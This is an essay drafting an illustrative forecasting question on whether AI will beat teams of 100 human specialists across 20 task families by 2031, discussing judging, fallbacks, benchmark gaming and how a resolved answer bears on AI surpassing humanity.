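The following draft is an illustration that nobody has adopted. It asks: **Will AI outperform organised teams of human specialists across cognitive work in a test held by the end of 2031?**

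| Part of the question | Draft terms |
|---|---|
| Comparator | For each family of tasks, 100 specialists, selected from applicants worldwide, work together for three months. |
| Frozen baseline | They may read anything published before the test, but may use only software released before 2022, and no language models. |
| Tasks | There are 20 families of cognitive work, each with 25 tasks that have no published answer. The judges keep the tasks secret until the test begins. |
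| AI's side | Any system or combination of systems may enter. It gets nine days and no human help. |
| Budget | Each side may spend $5 million per family, counting wages and computing at market prices. |
| Judges | The International Science Council appoints nine people whom no AI company has paid in the past five years. They recruit specialists to grade the work out of 100 without knowing who did it. |
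| Verdict | AI wins a family if it leads by at least 5 points and by at least two standard errors. The answer is Yes if it wins at least 18 families and trails by no more than 10 points in any other. |
| Deadline | Both sides finish by 31 December 2031, and the judges publish the scores by 30 June 2032. |
| Fallback | If the judges publish no scores by then, the question is void. |

The AI is compared with a small version of the best group that could be organised. A hundred people working for three months contribute 25 person-years, or one person-year per task. At $200,000 per person-year, the group costs $5 million. The AI gets about a tenth of the time, as in DeepMind's definition of superintelligence. The deadline is the later of the two years that Musk gave at Davos.

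The baseline restricts people to older tools but lets them use new knowledge, so both sides can use the same publications. The ban on newer software will be harder to impose each year, and by 2031 some specialists may never have worked without AI. The organisers would need to pay the teams well, supervise them, and let them practise with the older tools.

To pass, an AI must win at least 18 of the 20 families and reach a minimum score in every family, much as Metaculus's multiple-choice condition combines an average with a minimum. An AI that loses two families by narrow margins passes, but one that wins 19 and trails by 40 points at interpreting pictures fails. These thresholds are judgements, and another author could defend 16 or 20 wins just as well as 18, but they should be fixed before the test.

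Questions need a fallback because they often can't be resolved. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, estimate that Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions. They used AI to write questions and had an expert check 100 of them. Three had to be annulled because the necessary data were unavailable. In one of these cases, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection.

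If nobody pays for the test, voiding the question is fairer than answering No, which would treat a lack of money as evidence about AI. But voiding can still distort the forecast. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of being good enough to pass, and sponsors are 80% likely to pay for the test if it is but only 40% likely if it isn't. Then the test takes place in 60% of all cases and AI passes in 40% of all cases, so its chance of passing a test that takes place is two-thirds rather than one-half. To remove this bias, a sponsor could set aside the money before forecasting begins. The two sides would need $200 million between them, plus the cost of writing and grading the tasks.

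### Four attempts to break it

An AI that is superb at mathematics, programming and other tasks a computer can check, but poor at teaching or negotiation, should fail. But judges may favour tasks that are easy to grade, and the AI could pass if 18 of their 20 task families had checkable answers. To prevent this, the judges could publish a list of 60 families in advance, at most half of them with answers a computer can check. After the AI systems have entered, the judges would draw 20 families by lot, keeping the same proportion.

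The draft deliberately leaves out Metaculus's rule that one unified system must do everything. A developer could enter 20 specialised models together, which is fair for this question because humanity is also a collection of specialists.

A company may have an AI that would pass but refuse to enter it, for security reasons or because a good result would bring regulation. The judges would then correctly answer No even though AI had surpassed the human teams. They can't make a company participate, but they could reduce this risk by testing models inside the company under supervision, letting companies enter anonymously, and offering a large prize.

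Accepting a developer's statement instead of a test result, as Metaculus does, would let companies claim success without evidence. It is better to keep the test and ask specifically whether AI will outperform the teams in it. A No would mean only that no AI had done so in the test.

If judges can't follow the answers well enough to tell good work from bad, they will give both sides similar scores and the question will resolve No, even if AI's work is far better. If AI is merely more persuasive, they may give it wins it hasn't earned. Software can check some of this work, such as long proofs. In other task families, judges can build a proposed engine part or synthesise a proposed molecule and measure how well it works.

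That leaves work such as planning a school system, where graders must use judgement and results take years. To check the graders, the judges could secretly mix in pairs of answers whose relative quality they know from past results. If graders pick the better answer in fewer than, say, 80% of these pairs, the judges would discard the family and draw another by lot. This would improve reliability but also remove the families in which AI's superiority was hardest for people to recognise.

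With a prize and a public list of 60 families, developers would certainly train for the test. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, and that many contain questions that have leaked into training data. They recommend keeping test sets secret, with strict access controls. The judges in this draft could go further and write the tasks only after developers had submitted their models and could no longer change them.

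Developers can train on similar tasks even if the real ones are secret. This isn't necessarily cheating, since someone who practises for a driving test may learn to drive. But AI might do well on the 60 published families and badly on everything else. To guard against this, the judges could draw 15 of the test's 20 families from the published list, keep the other five secret, and require AI to win at least four of those five. They would have to write new tasks and choose new secret families for every later test.

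### Precision against relevance

Even with these repairs, the test would compare AI with 2,000 specialists, not with all of humanity. Each human team would spend one person-year on a problem, whereas DeepMind's hypothetical group would spend 300,000. The tasks must also fit into three months, which excludes most of what institutions do.

The organisers could make the test more relevant by measuring how human scores rise with team size. Suppose they also recruit teams of ten, which average 50 points, while the teams of 100 average 60. If every tenfold increase adds ten points, a team of 30,000 would average about 85. An AI that scored 70 would beat the teams of 100 but fall short of the estimate for a team of 30,000.

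This comparison is closer to what Musk's forecast is about, but its result is less certain because nobody knows whether the scores would keep rising at the same rate across a 300-fold increase in team size. Two statisticians could fit different curves to the same data and reach opposite conclusions.

*Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, from a group of forecasters, discusses a question that makes a different compromise. It is a Metaculus question about when world energy consumption will first exceed 130% of every prior year's. Official statistics would settle it, and a jump that large would mean something extraordinary had happened. But an AI could outthink humanity without using that much energy.

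At the other extreme, a market on Manifold relied on polls that left AGI and superintelligence undefined and let respondents decide whether they had arrived. Such a poll always produces a result, and its result reflects how people use the terms. But respondents can change their standards as they get used to better AI, so a forecaster has to predict public opinion as well as technology.

A definition can also be relevant and fairly clear but depend on something no one can observe. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold for a "superhuman AI researcher" at roughly the point where a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. This is a demanding standard, but no company is likely to face that choice, so someone would have to guess what it would do.

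Forecasters can keep a precise question and state separately how much they think it shows. If Q means that the answer to the question is Yes, and H means that AI has really exceeded humanity, then

P(H) = P(H if Q) × P(Q) + P(H if not Q) × P(not Q)

Suppose two people both give the illustrative question a 30% chance of Yes. One thinks there is a 90% chance that AI has exceeded humanity if the answer is Yes and a 10% chance if it is No, which gives 34% overall. The other puts those chances at 20% and 5%, which gives about 10%. Publishing the scores in June 2032 would show whether AI had passed the test, but the two could still disagree about whether it had exceeded humanity, because they disagree about what passing would mean.
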